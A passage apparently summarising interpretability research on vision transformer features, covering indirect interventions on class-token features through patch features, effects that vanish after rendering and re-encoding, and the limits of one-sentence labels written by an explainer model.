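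Features of the class token did better, at 87.0%. The decoder accepts only patch vectors, so the researchers change a class-token feature indirectly:

1. They compute how sensitive the class-token feature's activation is to each patch vector.
2. They find the patch features that are both active in the image and influential on the class-token feature.
3. They add up the decoder vectors of those patch features, weighted by influence, and move the patch vectors in that direction.

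An intervention's effect inside the encoder can be misleading. Moving the patches directly along the sensitivities, without going through patch features, raised the class-token feature by 342.5 inside the encoder at one strength. After rendering and re-encoding, the feature was 18.5 lower than before the intervention. The method with 128 patch features raised it by only 91.1 inside the encoder, but 31.9 of that gain remained after rendering and re-encoding.

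A large effect inside the network can therefore come from a state that no real image produces. This is also a concern for steering on a white image, which adds the same vector to every patch.

The same patch feature was the most influential one for all three class-token features that the paper breaks down in detail. It is more active on the background than on the object, and the researchers think it helps signal that an object is present. The benchmark's background filter would exclude such a feature.

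### Features that one sentence can't describe

Some features may have no short label, whatever evidence the explainer has. On the 200 bird features, labels fell further behind images as the explainer got more evidence, and the gap reached 5.8 points when it had all three kinds.

Part of this comes from the format, because the prompt asked for one concise sentence and a longer description might have done better. The comparison also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 understood the feature from the images, because it could match a test photograph to the examples by general resemblance. The strict similarity rule for pairs makes such matching harder but doesn't rule it out.

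Class-token features may be especially hard to put into words. The patch features behind one class-token feature responded to different things, including colour, shape and the presence of an object. Changing a class-token feature through patch features was reliably more selective than using the raw sensitivities only with more than 32 patch features. A short label such as "grey neck with black spots" may describe only the most visible result of such a combination.
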